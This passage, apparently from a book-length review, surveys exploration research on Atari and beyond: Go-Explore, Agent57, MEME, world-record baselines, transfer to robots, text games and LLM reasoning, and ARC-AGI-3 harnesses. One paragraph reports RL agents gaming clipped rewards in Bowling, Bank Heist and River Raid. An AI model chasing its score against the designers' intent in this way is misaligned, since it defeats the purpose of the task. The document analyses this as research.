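The last step addresses the problem the sceptics had raised, that a new state comes with very few examples. Learning to travel also helps in a way that saved states cannot, because a network that has learned to climb one ladder can use the skill on another. By the end, exploring with the network had discovered about four times as many cells as exploring at random. Another research team had independently built a similar agent in 2019, which is further evidence that the idea does not depend on resets.

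The policy-based version averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge after 12 billion frames, and 20,093 on Pitfall after 10 billion. But it used informed cells. Its network receives its goals as rooms and positions, so it seems to need the hand-written code even while it plays, which the networks from the robustification phase did not. These are the combinations that Ecoffet and colleagues tested in 2020:

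| How the search returns to a cell | Plain cells | Informed cells |
|---|---|---|
| Restores a saved state | 43,791 on Montezuma's Revenge; 6,954 on Pitfall | 1,731,645 on Montezuma's Revenge; 102,571 on Pitfall |
| Travels there with a trained network | not tested | 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge; 20,093 on Pitfall |

Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that Go-Explore's performance does not come merely from restoring saved states. Their results support this, since the version without saved states scored 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge, more than eight times the best earlier score. But with the same kind of cells, the version with saved states scored almost 18 times as much on that game and five times as much on Pitfall. They did not test a version with neither resets nor game-specific code, the combination that would have met the benchmark's original terms.

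### What "solved" meant

Part of the disagreement was about what "solved" meant. Several milestones in the 2018 announcement could each count as solving Montezuma's Revenge. One is finishing the first level, which RND had done in one run out of ten. Another is finishing the third. Go-Explore did this, and Lehman and colleagues said it had therefore solved the entire game, because all later levels are nearly identical. They also compared its scores with a human expert's average of 34,900 and with the human world record of 1,219,200, which they called the strictest definition of superhuman performance. The 2020 work used a much lower threshold, the average human score of 4,753.

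The versions compare with these milestones as follows:

| Version | Average score | Levels finished | Average human (4,753) | Expert (34,900) | World record (1,219,200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND, 2018 | 11,347 | first, in one run of ten | passed | not passed | not passed |
| Plain cells, November 2018, no-op starts | 35,410 | first | passed | passed | not passed |
| Plain cells, December 2018 | 33,836 | not reported | passed | not passed | not passed |
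| Plain cells, 2019 | 43,763 | first, in 99.8% of games | passed | passed | not passed |
| Informed cells, November 2018, no-op starts | 469,209 | 29 on average | passed | passed | best games only |
| Informed cells, 2019 | 666,474 | 49.7 on average | passed | passed | best games only |
| Informed cells, 2020 | 1,731,645 | at least three | passed | passed | passed |
| Policy-based, informed cells, 2020 | 97,728 | not reported | passed | passed | not passed |

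Uber's claim that Go-Explore had finished all three different levels was true of the version with informed cells, both when Uber made it and later with sticky actions. But the announcement's title did not mention the hand-written code that this version depended on. The plain version had finished only the first level. Its narrow lead over the expert disappeared when it was first retrained with sticky actions, then returned in the 2019 paper.

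The world record is the most impressive of these milestones but the weakest evidence of exploration. Once a player reaches the repeating levels, a higher score depends on avoiding mistakes for as long as the test lasts. Ecoffet and colleagues report that, without the time limit, one of their 2020 agents frequently passed 40 million points after the equivalent of about 58 hours of play.

Using the average human's score as the threshold has the opposite problem. By that definition, RND had already solved Montezuma's Revenge a month before Uber's announcement, although it rarely got past the first level. Earlier agents had already beaten the average human on four of the eleven games in the 2020 study: Montezuma's Revenge, Freeway, Gravitar and Venture. Go-Explore was the first to do so under sticky actions on the other seven, including Pitfall, where the plain version beat the average human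 by fewer than 500 points.

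## Agent57: beating the average human on all 57 games

Go-Explore beat the average human on eleven hard games by restoring saved states and searching without randomness. In March 2020, shortly before that result appeared, DeepMind announced Agent57, which started every game from the beginning and used no saved states, demonstrations or game-specific code. With one group of settings, it scored above the average human on all 57 standard Atari games. This was much closer to the benchmark's original terms, although the test conditions and the human reference both made the claim easier to meet than it sounds.

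### Never Give Up

Agent57 extends Never Give Up (NGU), an agent that Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) had described a month earlier. NGU combines two measures of novelty so that its exploration bonus, unlike RND's, does not fade permanently.

The first measure covers only the current game. At every step, the program adds a description of the screen to a memory and compares it with the ten most similar descriptions already there:

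within-game bonus = 1 / (√(sum of the ten similarities) + 0.001)

An identical description has a similarity of 1, and one at the usual distance between neighbours has a similarity of about 0.001. If all ten neighbours are at the usual distance, the bonus is about 10. One exact match lowers it to about 1, and ten exact matches lower it to about 0.3. The program empties the memory before each game, so the bonus for reaching a distant room can be as large in the thousandth game as in the first.

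The second measure covers all of training. It multiplies the first bonus by a number between 1 and 5, based on RND's prediction error, with higher numbers for places that are still unfamiliar. Since the multiplier never falls below 1, the agent can always earn the first bonus for going back to places it knows.

The descriptions come from a network trained to predict, from two consecutive screens, which action the agent took between them. This encourages the network to ignore anything the agent can't influence, which guards against the noisy-TV problem.

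A bonus that never fades could distract the agent from scoring points. NGU therefore trains one network to follow 32 policies, each with a different weight β on the bonus, from 0 to 0.3. The policy with a β of 0 is trained to maximize only the game's score, but it can learn from what the more exploratory policies find. NGU averaged 8,400 points on Pitfall and was the first agent to score above zero there without demonstrations or hand-written features.

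### What Agent57 added

NGU played equally often with each of its 32 policies, whether or not they were useful in that game. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, added a bandit, an algorithm for choosing repeatedly between options whose payoffs are uncertain. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Agent57 plays 256 copies of a game in parallel, and each copy has its own bandit, which picks a policy before every game. Half the time it picks at random. Otherwise it takes the policy with the highest value of

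average score in recent games + 1 / √(number of recent games with this policy)

The bandit chooses among policies using only the game's own score over the last 160 episodes, so it favours exploratory policies only while they bring in points. In Gravitar and Beam Rider, Agent57 began with exploratory policies and later moved to greedier ones. A researcher could achieve something similar by tuning the settings separately for each game, but the benchmark was supposed to rule that out. Agent57 does this tuning itself during training, using the same procedure in every game.

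The policies also differ in how heavily they weight distant rewards. Agent57 raised the highest discount factor from 0.997 to 0.9999, mainly for games like Skiing. In Skiing, the player races downhill through gates and receives the whole reward at the bottom, including a five-second penalty for each missed gate. A reward 1,000 steps away keeps 5% of its value at a discount factor of 0.997 and 90% at 0.9999. Training R2D2, the DeepMind agent on which NGU was built, became very unstable when the researchers used 0.9999 for every game. Agent57's bandit can instead choose a discount factor that suits each game.

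Agent57 also used two separate networks to estimate future points and future bonuses. The researchers illustrated the reason with a room that is empty except for one coin, where the episode ends when the agent takes the coin. A policy that seeks points should go straight to the coin, while an exploratory one should avoid it and visit every other square. NGU's single network struggled to learn both when the bonus was large. Surround poses a similar conflict, because trapping the opponent scores a point but sends the player back to the start. NGU scored −9.3 there, barely better than random play at −10, and Agent57 scored 9.5 out of a possible 10.

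### Scores and margins

Agent57 passed the average human on 51 games within 5 billion frames. Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye took longer, and Skiing took the longest, at 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play.

These are its results on the two best-known hard games, followed by its three narrowest margins. The last column is the human-normalised score.

| Game | Random play | Average human | Agent57 | Normalised |
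|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 9,352 | 197% |
| Pitfall | −229 | 6,464 | 18,756 | 284% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 79,716 | 115% |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 32.6 | 110% |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −4,203 | 101% |

Agent57 beat the average human score on Skiing by 134 points, but the published uncertainty on its score is 608 points. That score is also the highest average the runs reached at any point during training. Many papers report scores this way, but the method is generous when the claim depends on exceeding the human score.

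Little of this success depended on the exploration bonus. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues gave a version of R2D2 the bandit and the range of discount factors, but no bonus. It beat the average human on 54 games, all except Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye. Taïga and colleagues had likewise found that simpler bonuses helped on very few games. On Montezuma's Revenge, Agent57 scored half as much as NGU, which averaged 19,094 in the same comparison.

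### Why the worst game matters

By the usual summary statistics, Agent57 was not the best Atari agent of its time:

| Agent | Games above the average human | Mean | Median | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent57 | 57 | 4,766% | 1,933% | 117% |
| R2D2 with bandit | 54 | 5,462% | 2,358% | 93% |
| MuZero | 51 | 5,662% | 2,382% | 0.03% |
| NGU | 51 | 3,422% | 1,360% | 64% |

MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans ahead with a learned model of the game, has the highest mean and median, but it scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall and did worse than random play on Skiing. These failures barely affect the mean because a few games allow enormous scores. MuZero reached 27,469% on Beam Rider, which alone adds 482 percentage points to its mean over 57 games, more than enough to offset a drop from 100% to zero on four other games. The median is even less sensitive to failure, since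 an agent can score zero on its 28 worst games without changing it.

The minimum score over all games shows whether there is any game the agent can't learn, which is closer to what a test of general competence should measure. But it ignores the agent's scores on every other game, and it depends heavily on how good the human was at the agent's weakest game. Beating the average human requires nearly perfect play on Skiing, where the human covered 92% of the distance from random play to the best possible score of −3,272. It requires very little on Breakout, where the human scored 30.5 and MuZero scored 864.

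### The objection to the test conditions

In their 2020 paper, Ecoffet and colleagues objected that DeepMind had tested Agent57 under "easier, mostly deterministic conditions". In Agent57's published settings, sticky actions were off and games started with up to 30 no-ops, after which the game was deterministic. Go-Explore was tested with both no-ops and sticky actions, and it still outscored Agent57 on seven of the eleven games. Agent57 scored higher on Gravitar, Pitfall, Solaris and Venture.

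The objection is right about the test, but Agent57 probably did not succeed by memorising button presses. It learned from the screen while its 256 copies took random actions at various rates, and its settings include 1% random actions during evaluation. The narrow margin on Skiing is the more serious problem, because even a slight loss from sticky actions would have meant that Agent57 beat the average human on only 56 games.

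DeepMind's Agent57 paper lists the 2019 version of Go-Explore among methods that "side-step the exploration problem" with hand-written features, domain knowledge or privileged training. The nearest thing to a reply on sticky actions came two years later in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022), by a team that included several of Agent57's developers. The paper reported similar results with and without sticky actions for an improved agent called MEME. It also described Go-Explore's method of shrinking the screen as "highly specific to Atari".

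MEME's results suggest that this family of agents does not need games to be deterministic, though they can't confirm Agent57's own 1% margin on Skiing. The remark about shrunken screens raises a fair doubt about other domains, but by 2020 Go-Explore was choosing the picture size automatically for each Atari game. Agent57 had the advantage of an easier test, and Go-Explore had the advantage of saved states.

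### World records instead of an average player

Seven months before Agent57, *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) argued that the human reference was too weak to support claims of superhuman play. The reference player had about two hours with each game, according to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Toromanoff and colleagues found world records for 58 games. On the usual scale, where the reference player is 100%, the median record was about 4,400%.

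They then replaced the reference player in the formula with the record, so that a score of 100% meant matching the best human result.

They tested Rainbow, then a leading agent, and their own improved version, Rainbow-IQN. Both trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions. Rainbow's median score was 2.83% and Rainbow-IQN's was 3.13%, so on half the games even the better agent covered at most about 3% of the distance from random play to the record. Rainbow-IQN beat the record on four games.

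The time limit also affects this comparison. In most papers, each game ended after 30 minutes, while people had set the records over several hours. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore let games run for up to 100 hours, but stopped a game if the agent went five minutes without a reward. With a 30-minute limit, Rainbow-IQN would have beaten only one record.

Some of the failures had little to do with exploration. The training procedure clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1, so in Bowling the agent learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one at a time. In Bank Heist it found a bonus that reappeared whenever it changed level, and kept collecting it until time ran out. In River Raid it shot fuel containers for immediate points instead of picking up the fuel, and soon died.

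Agent57's published scores can be put on the same scale, using the record for Montezuma's Revenge that Go-Explore's developers cited and the records listed in *GDI* (2021) for the other games:

| Game | Agent57, average human = 100% | Agent57, world record = 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 197% | 0.8% |
| Asteroids | 322% | 1.4% |
| Berzerk | 2,449% | 5.8% |
| Beam Rider | 1,812% | 30% |
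| Freeway | 110% | 86% |
| Asterix | 11,951% | 99% |
| Alien | 4,310% | 118% |

Agent57 had a 30-minute limit, which lowers its scores in games that a good player can continue almost indefinitely. Even so, how it compares with humans depends heavily on which humans are chosen. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledged that the usual human reference might underestimate what people can do, and wrote that their result "by no means marks the end of Atari research".

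Later agents came closer to the records. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) gives a mean of 71.3% and a median of 50.6% for the agent GDI-H³, trained for 200 million frames. It also lists Go-Explore, with a mean of 71.8%. But the Go-Explore scores in that table, such as 959,312 on Alien, match the scores of the memorised routes from its search phase, so they don't belong in the same ranking as agents that react to the screen. As of August 2025, *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* put the best agent, LBC, at a mean of 76.7% and reported that no agent had passed 80%.

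### The same threshold with 200 times less play

MEME beat the average human on all 57 games within 390 million frames, compared with Agent57's 78 billion. That is about 75 days of continuous play per game instead of 41 years. The reduction ranged from 9-fold on Road Runner to 721-fold on Skiing.

Kapturowski and colleagues kept Agent57's exploration bonus and its bandit, and mainly made the learning faster and more stable. Their most important change was to the target that the network learns from. Agents of this kind usually compute the target with an older copy of the network, because a target that shifts with every update can make training unstable. But information about a rare reward then spreads only as fast as the program refreshes the copy, which Agent57 did every 1,500 updates. Their agent, MEME, computes the target with the current network. To keep training stable, it skips an update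 if the network's estimate is already far from the old copy's and the update would push it further away.

MEME also trains all 32 policies on every piece of experience, whereas Agent57 trained only the policy that had collected it. If one policy happens to reach a treasure, all 32 can learn from it.

After a billion frames, a small fraction of Agent57's training, MEME had a median score of 1,185%, well below Agent57's 1,933%. But its 5th percentile was slightly higher, at 119%, so it was the better agent when judged by the worst games.

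However, Kapturowski and colleagues tuned its settings on eight games, including Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Skiing and Solaris, which are among the games most likely to decide whether an agent beats the average human on all 57. The same settings then worked on the other 49 games, which is good evidence that they were not narrowly fitted to the eight. But because the settings were tuned on the hardest games, the results on those games don't show how well the agent would do on hard games it wasn't tuned for.

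### One recipe, trained anew for each game

For both Agent57 and MEME, the researchers trained a new network from scratch on each game, so neither produced a single network that can play all 57. *Learning to Play* accurately describes the Atari work as "a single architecture" learning to play many different games. The general part is the learning procedure, which needed no manual changes between games.

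This is a real achievement, and the kind of generality the Atari benchmark was designed to measure. But it is little evidence of whether anything learned in one game would help in another, or of how well the procedure would work outside Atari. Kapturowski and colleagues left a single network for all the games, three-dimensional worlds and more complex actions to future work.

*A Generalist Agent* (2022) came closer to a single player for all the games. Its network, Gato, used the same weights for Atari, robotics and other tasks, and beat the average human on 23 Atari games. A version trained only on Atari did so on 44 of 51. Both learned from recordings of play by other reinforcement learning agents, which had also scored below the average human on the remaining seven games. Gato showed that one set of weights can hold many skills, but it relied on other agents to explore the games.

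Agents trained separately for each game still outperformed general-purpose models in November 2026, at least in short games. *AtariBench* (2026) compared them with Gemini 3.1 Pro and other vision-language models, which take in pictures and text. The specialised agents came first on 14 of 16 games. Each game lasted 30 seconds and had no sticky actions, so the comparison tested quick reactions much more than long exploration.

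*Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports similarly uneven results for models that turn pictures and instructions into actions. Its method, PDF, reached 833% of the average human's score on Boxing, but only 26% on Alien, 6% on Asterix and 2% on Beam Rider. Agent57 had scored above 1,800% on each of the last three games six years earlier.

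Researchers are still rebuilding the benchmark. *JAXtari* (2026) introduces a faster version of the Atari environment that is easier to modify. Unlike scores on the original 57 games, results on modified games could show whether an agent has learned to play or has only adapted to one fixed version of each game.

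## Which Atari methods worked on other problems

An unrelated problem tests a method harder than a modified Atari game does, because researchers can see how much of the method they have to rebuild. A domain-specific hack should fail on such a problem, or need so much new hand-written code that little of the original is left. Researchers have tried two ideas from the work on Montezuma's Revenge on unrelated problems: returning to saved states, as Go-Explore does, and starting near the end of a known solution, as the backward algorithm does.

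### A simulated robot arm

Ecoffet and colleagues compared Go-Explore with a bonus-driven agent on a simulated robot arm with nine joints. The arm had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of which were behind latched doors. Neither the bonus-driven agent nor PPO without a bonus found the reward in 20 runs of a billion frames each.

Go-Explore's search found a way to place the object in all 200 runs. Robustification then produced a reliable policy in 198 of 200 attempts, the 99% success rate that Ecoffet and colleagues report. An attempt counted as a success once the arm had placed the object correctly more than 98.5% of the time over a long stretch of training.

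The algorithm itself needed only small changes, such as exploring for 30 random actions per round instead of 100. The cells, however, had to be new. Ecoffet and colleagues built them from facts inside the simulator:

- the position of the gripper on a coarse three-dimensional grid,
- whether one or both of its fingers were touching the object,
- whether the object was on the target shelf,
- the positions of the door and its latch, if the shelf had them.

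Someone who already understood the task chose these facts. They can't explain the whole result, since the bonus-driven agent had the same cells, but a less careful choice can ruin the search. Gallouédec and Dellandréa tried Go-Explore on another simulated arm, using a plain grid that recorded the positions of the gripper and the object but not whether the gripper was holding it. The method explored only slightly better than random actions and never learned to grasp. They attribute this to the cells, though their version also used a trained network to return to earlier cells instead of restoring saved states, which makes the problem harder.

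Their own program, Latent Go-Explore, uses a learned description instead of cells. On the arm, it learned this description much as Never Give Up does, by predicting which action the arm had taken. It then picked goals in rarely visited parts of this description, travelled there and explored further. It covered significantly more ground than every other method they tested on the arm. The experiment had no task and no reward, so it does not show whether the arm could have learned to fill a shelf.

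Learning the description removed much of the manual work, but some remained. Gallouédec and Dellandréa had three ways of learning it and used whichever worked best on each problem. They also tuned the program's settings separately for the arm, a maze and Atari. On the two hard Atari games, Latent Go-Explore did slightly better than a version of Go-Explore without saved states or domain knowledge, but it discovered far fewer cells than the full Go-Explore. It also relies on every episode starting in the same state, so it doesn't suit games that generate a new map each time.

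### Text games

*Exploration Based Language Learning for Text-Based Games* (Madotto, Namazifar and colleagues, 2020) applied Go-Explore to games without graphics, in which the player reads a description of a room and types commands such as "go north". Two of Go-Explore's developers coauthored the paper.

In a game with a single coin hidden at least 30 moves away, Go-Explore's search found the coin after about 205,000 commands on average. The better of two agents with exploration bonuses needed 509,000. This comparison is fairer than most on Atari because Go-Explore's total includes the commands it used to return to saved places.

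The harder test was a set of 4,440 cooking games, in which the player gathers ingredients and follows a recipe. The search won 4,279 of them, or 96%, after Madotto and colleagues had made three changes:

- They defined a cell by converting each word of the room description into a list of numbers, adding up the lists, attaching the current score and rounding the result. Including the score made the search much faster.
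- They let the search choose only from a list of valid commands, which these games supply. The list had 14 entries on average, while free typing allows an astronomical number of commands. Some games, such as *Zork I*, supply no list, and Madotto and colleagues expected the search to struggle there.
- They replaced the backward algorithm with plain imitation of the winning routes.

The finished network was also given a harder test than the Atari networks, which only played the game they had trained on. Madotto and colleagues trained it on some of the cooking games and tested it on 444 others with different maps and ingredients. It composed its commands word by word, without the list, and won 207 games. The best comparison agent won 37, even though it had the list.

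A program that a competitor had tailored to the cooking games by hand still scored higher, earning up to 91.9% of the available points on its test games. The network trained on Go-Explore's routes earned 51% on a different set of test games. Madotto and colleagues reply that the tailored program relied on filling in templates, which probably limits its use elsewhere. They are likely right, but a comparison based only on scores would have favored the tailored program.

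### A language model as the judge of what is interesting

*Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) uses the language model GPT-4 in place of the hand-written rules in the original Go-Explore, which Clune also worked on. GPT-4 picks the most promising state from the list of saved states, chooses the actions to try from there, and decides whether each new state is interesting enough to save. Researchers still write a short description of each environment, but they don't have to say in advance what counts as progress.

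They tested the program on an arithmetic puzzle called the Game of 24, on moving one object next to another in a small grid world, and on a cooking game. They then removed GPT-4 from one decision at a time. These are the success rates:

| Version | Game of 24 | Grid world | Cooking game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 makes all three decisions | 100% | 84% | 92% |
| Random choice of saved state | 96% | 48% | 76% |
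| Every new state saved | 93% | 64% | 64% |
| Random actions | 68% | 24% | 0% |
| None of the three decisions by GPT-4 | 61% | 4% | 0% |
| Classic Go-Explore | 38% | 4% | 0% |

Intelligent Go-Explore's performance fell most when random actions replaced GPT-4's choices, which means much of its success comes from what GPT-4 already knew about arithmetic and kitchens. The archive of saved states also mattered. In another text game, where the player looks for a coin in a maze, Intelligent Go-Explore found the coin, but three other agents built on GPT-4 never did.

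The last row of the table makes classic Go-Explore look weaker than it is. Go-Explore was given only 150 actions for the arithmetic puzzle and 250 for the grid world, whereas the original search ran for millions of rounds. The experiment shows that a language model can succeed with far less searching, but not that the old rules would have failed in the longer runs they were designed for.

Lu and colleagues still assumed that the program can restore a saved state. They also stopped once they had found a solution, without training a player to repeat it. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) proposes a successor to their method and objects that "promising" is an ill-defined instruction to give a language model.

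### Starting partway through a worked solution

Training a language model to solve maths problems often raises the same difficulty as Montezuma's Revenge. The model writes out a solution, and a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. In GRPO, a common training algorithm, the model learns from the difference between each attempt and the average:

advantage = reward − average reward over all attempts at the same problem

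If every attempt at a problem fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports that one small model failed all 32 attempts on more than half the problems in a training set.

The backward algorithm suits language models unusually well because restoring a saved state doesn't require a simulator. A language model's state is the text so far, so developers can start the model near the end of a solution by giving it the earlier steps of a worked answer.

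Xi, Chen and colleagues did this with Llama 2, an open model from Meta, in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which cites Salimans and Chen among its inspirations. They cut each worked solution at five or six points and first copied the Atari schedule, moving the starting point from the end of the solution to the beginning. This averaged 62.8 over eight reasoning tasks, compared with 61.5 for ordinary reinforcement learning, a gain of only 1.3 points. Performance dropped sharply each time the starting point moved, perhaps because the model had overfitted to the easy stages. Mixing all the starting points from the start of training raised the average to 65.6.

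This reverses the result on Montezuma's Revenge, where Salimans and Chen found that the gradual schedule was essential and random starting points achieved little. Starting from partial solutions carried over from Atari without the gradual schedule, probably because the language model could already solve many of these problems from the beginning and didn't need the schedule to reach a reward.

A month later, an appendix to *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reported another attempt at the backward schedule, with a Llama 2 model of the same size and school-level maths problems. The gain was negligible, according to Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*. The appendix suggested that the method might do better on problems with more steps.

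Amani and colleagues tested this suggestion with an artificial 16-step puzzle. The model has about an even chance of guessing each step correctly, so it gets the whole answer right about once in 65,536 attempts (2¹⁶). Their program adjusts the help for each problem separately, revealing more of the solution after poor results and less after good ones. With this help, a small model learned the puzzle in under 700 rounds of training. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned only the correct format, and the mixture that Xi and colleagues had used was still imperfect after 16,000 rounds.

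They had designed the puzzle to show this advantage, and the gains were smaller on real maths problems. On a hard set, the larger of two models improved its accuracy from 9.1% to 12.5%. On school-level problems, the simpler mixture did slightly better than their program. The help made no difference for models that could already solve nearly every training problem, as one would expect of a remedy for hard exploration.

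Interest in the idea has grown since, and *KnowRL* (2026) lists seven methods that give a language model the first part of a solution as a hint. The methods differ in how they set the size of the hint. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), the model gets one more segment of the solution after failing every attempt at a problem, and one fewer after any success. Qu and colleagues found that a short, fixed hint was enough if the model practised each hard problem both with and without it. They first tried rewarding the model for more varied word choices, but its output became increasingly random and it solved hardly any more problems. After training with hints, their model solved up to 58% of recent competition problems on the first attempt without a hint, compared with 48% before training.

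A model could also learn to rely on its hints, and its success in training would then be weak evidence of how well it performs without them. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives that the less a success depends on the hint, the more it improves the model's performance without one. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) addresses the problem by using hints to produce successful attempts, then training the model as if it had seen only the original question.

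All of these methods need a worked solution for each training problem, just as the backward algorithm needed a recording. But the final test uses new problems without hints, so a higher score is evidence of a skill. The Atari agents, by contrast, were tested on the same game the recording came from.

### What carried over and what did not

None of these studies reused the description of rooms and keys that produced Go-Explore's highest scores. Even Pitfall shared only part of it. Gallouédec and Dellandréa argue that a cell design generally can't serve another task or environment. The robot arm comes closest to reuse, because its cells also record where the agent is, what it is holding and how far it has got. That pattern can help the next designer, but they still have to write the code.

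The different versions of Go-Explore had little else in common:

| Version | What describes a place | How it returns | How it explores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, informed cells | Room, position, keys, level | Saved state | Random buttons |
| Robot arm | Gripper, grip, shelf, door | Saved state | Random movements |
| Text games | Words of the description, score | Stored commands | Random valid commands |
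| Latent Go-Explore | Learned by a network | Trained network | Random actions |
| Intelligent Go-Explore | Text or image, judged by GPT-4 | Saved state | Actions chosen by GPT-4 |

The methods in every row still remember places, return to one and explore from there. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that this may be a basic feature of learning, and their case is stronger than it was in 2018. A narrow problem can isolate one difficulty, and a solution that relies on a lot of special help can still show what earlier methods lacked. Researchers can then look for a general replacement for that help, as they did when they replaced the hand-written cells with learned descriptions and a language model.

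These ideas also had sources outside Montezuma's Revenge. Xi and colleagues trace the practice of starting from intermediate states to work published as early as 2002, and they cite a 2017 method that moved the starting point backwards from the goal. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that their archive resembles MAP-Elites, an earlier algorithm that collects varied solutions to a problem. The game's main contribution may have been to make the ideas famous, because they worked so well on a problem where other methods had failed.

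Later successes are biased evidence for a method, because people notice transfer mainly when it happens. A team that tries Go-Explore on a new problem and fails may never publish the result, or may mention it in an appendix, as happened with the backward schedule. Go-Explore's developers helped write two of the studies described here, and they had good reason to keep adjusting the method until it worked. Success is also easier to claim if researchers can replace the cells, the actions and the second phase and still call the result Go-Explore. A stricter test would fix the whole method before anyone chose the new problem.

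The robot arm and text game results are good evidence that returning to saved places works outside Atari, but not that the game-specific code behind Go-Explore's highest Atari scores does.

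## ARC-AGI-3: how much the harness contributes

A language model needs a program around it, called a harness, to play a game. The harness supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory, and developers can write as much knowledge of a game into it as Go-Explore's cells contained. In 2026, the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 became the main test case for how much of a score comes from the harness rather than the model.

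### Unfamiliar games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds AI benchmarks, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 and described it in the technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The benchmark is a set of small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win.

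Human players of Montezuma's Revenge benefit from knowing what keys and doors are for. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to remove this advantage by avoiding letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". Players can rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals. The target was for random play to solve a level at most once in 10,000 attempts, except for the first level of each game, which is a tutorial. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

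The score depends on how many actions the player needs on first meeting the game:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The human figure is the median among people who completed the level. If that median is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A cap prevents one lucky shortcut from inflating the total, and later levels count for more. Go-Explore's search, which took millions of random actions, would score close to zero under this rule however far it got.

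A score of 100% is well above what an average person would get, because the human baseline excludes people who got stuck. OpenAI later estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

The benchmark has 25 public games, which anyone can play. Another 55 are semi-private. The foundation uses them to test commercial models, so the companies' servers receive them but the public doesn't. The last 55 are fully private and are used in an annual competition.

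### Skill bought with knowledge or data

François Chollet, who designed the benchmark and co-founded the foundation, had explained the reasoning behind it in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise it as high as they like by adding prior knowledge or training data. He thought intelligence should be judged by how efficiently a system learns skills it was not prepared for. In these terms, Go-Explore gained skill from prior knowledge through its code for reading Pitfall's room number, and DQfD gained skill from training data through its recordings of human play.

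Developers had also used task-specific engineering and training data to raise scores on Chollet's earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and 2. These were collections of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The winner of a 2020 contest got about 20% with a brute-force search through hand-written operations. The 2025 winner got 24% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, partly by training on artificially generated puzzles.

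The foundation suspects that the large AI companies' models have also trained on such puzzles, deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, it presented the grids as numbers and never mentioned colours or the benchmark's name. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as the benchmark's colour code does.

*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two kinds of overfitting:

- Task-specific overfitting means building or training a system with knowledge of particular games and then testing it on the same games. To show how easy this is, the foundation published a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, much as the Brute replayed button presses on Atari.
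- Domain-specific overfitting means preparing a system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, by training it on many imitations or by writing suitable strategies into its harness. Such a system could do well on hidden games and still be no better at anything else.

Hidden games reveal only the first kind, so to limit the second, the foundation decided in March that its official leaderboard would use no harness. Every model would get the same short prompt, stating that it was playing a game and should try to win. The models would have no tools, and their replies would carry over to the next turn. At release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.50%. Results obtained with harnesses could go on a separate community leaderboard, but the foundation warned against treating them as evidence of progress towards general intelligence.

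### The same model with and without a harness

The foundation based its decision partly on an experiment with researchers at Duke University. They built a harness with access to only three of the public games, LS20, FT09 and VC33. A few dozen screens are enough to fill a model's working memory, so the harness let the model write Python code to search the record of its past moves. The foundation then tested the harness on the full public set.

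On a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. The model and game were the same in both tests, and the gap is too large to be luck, so this is good evidence of the harness's contribution. The 97.1% score also shows that the model could read the screens and send moves well enough to play. On another game, BP35, the same model scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

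The foundation concluded that specially engineered harnesses work on games their builders have seen but don't carry over to unseen ones. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* similarly reports scores of 97.1% on a known game and zero on an unfamiliar one. But the 97.1% was on TR87, which was not one of the three games the Duke researchers had worked with, so their harness did carry over to a new game.

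ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent by the same Duke researchers with a self-reported average of 50.2% across the public games. Even if the agent scored 100% on all three games the researchers had worked with, it must have averaged about 43% on the other 22. If the agent is the harness from the experiment, without later tuning, the harness helped on many games it was not built for.

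BP35 also seems unusually hard. The same model scored 0.2% on it with another company's harness, and a later model scored 8.8% with an elaborate harness. The pair of scores shows that a harness can make an enormous difference on one game and none on another, but it is weak evidence that harnesses generally fail on unseen games.

### The 36% claim of launch week

The company Symbolica announced a much higher score on the day the benchmark came out. Its *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported an unverified 36.08% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent passed 113 of 182 levels and finished seven of the 25 games. Symbolica compared its score with 0.25% for Opus 4.6 on its own, and said its run cost $1,005 instead of $8,900.

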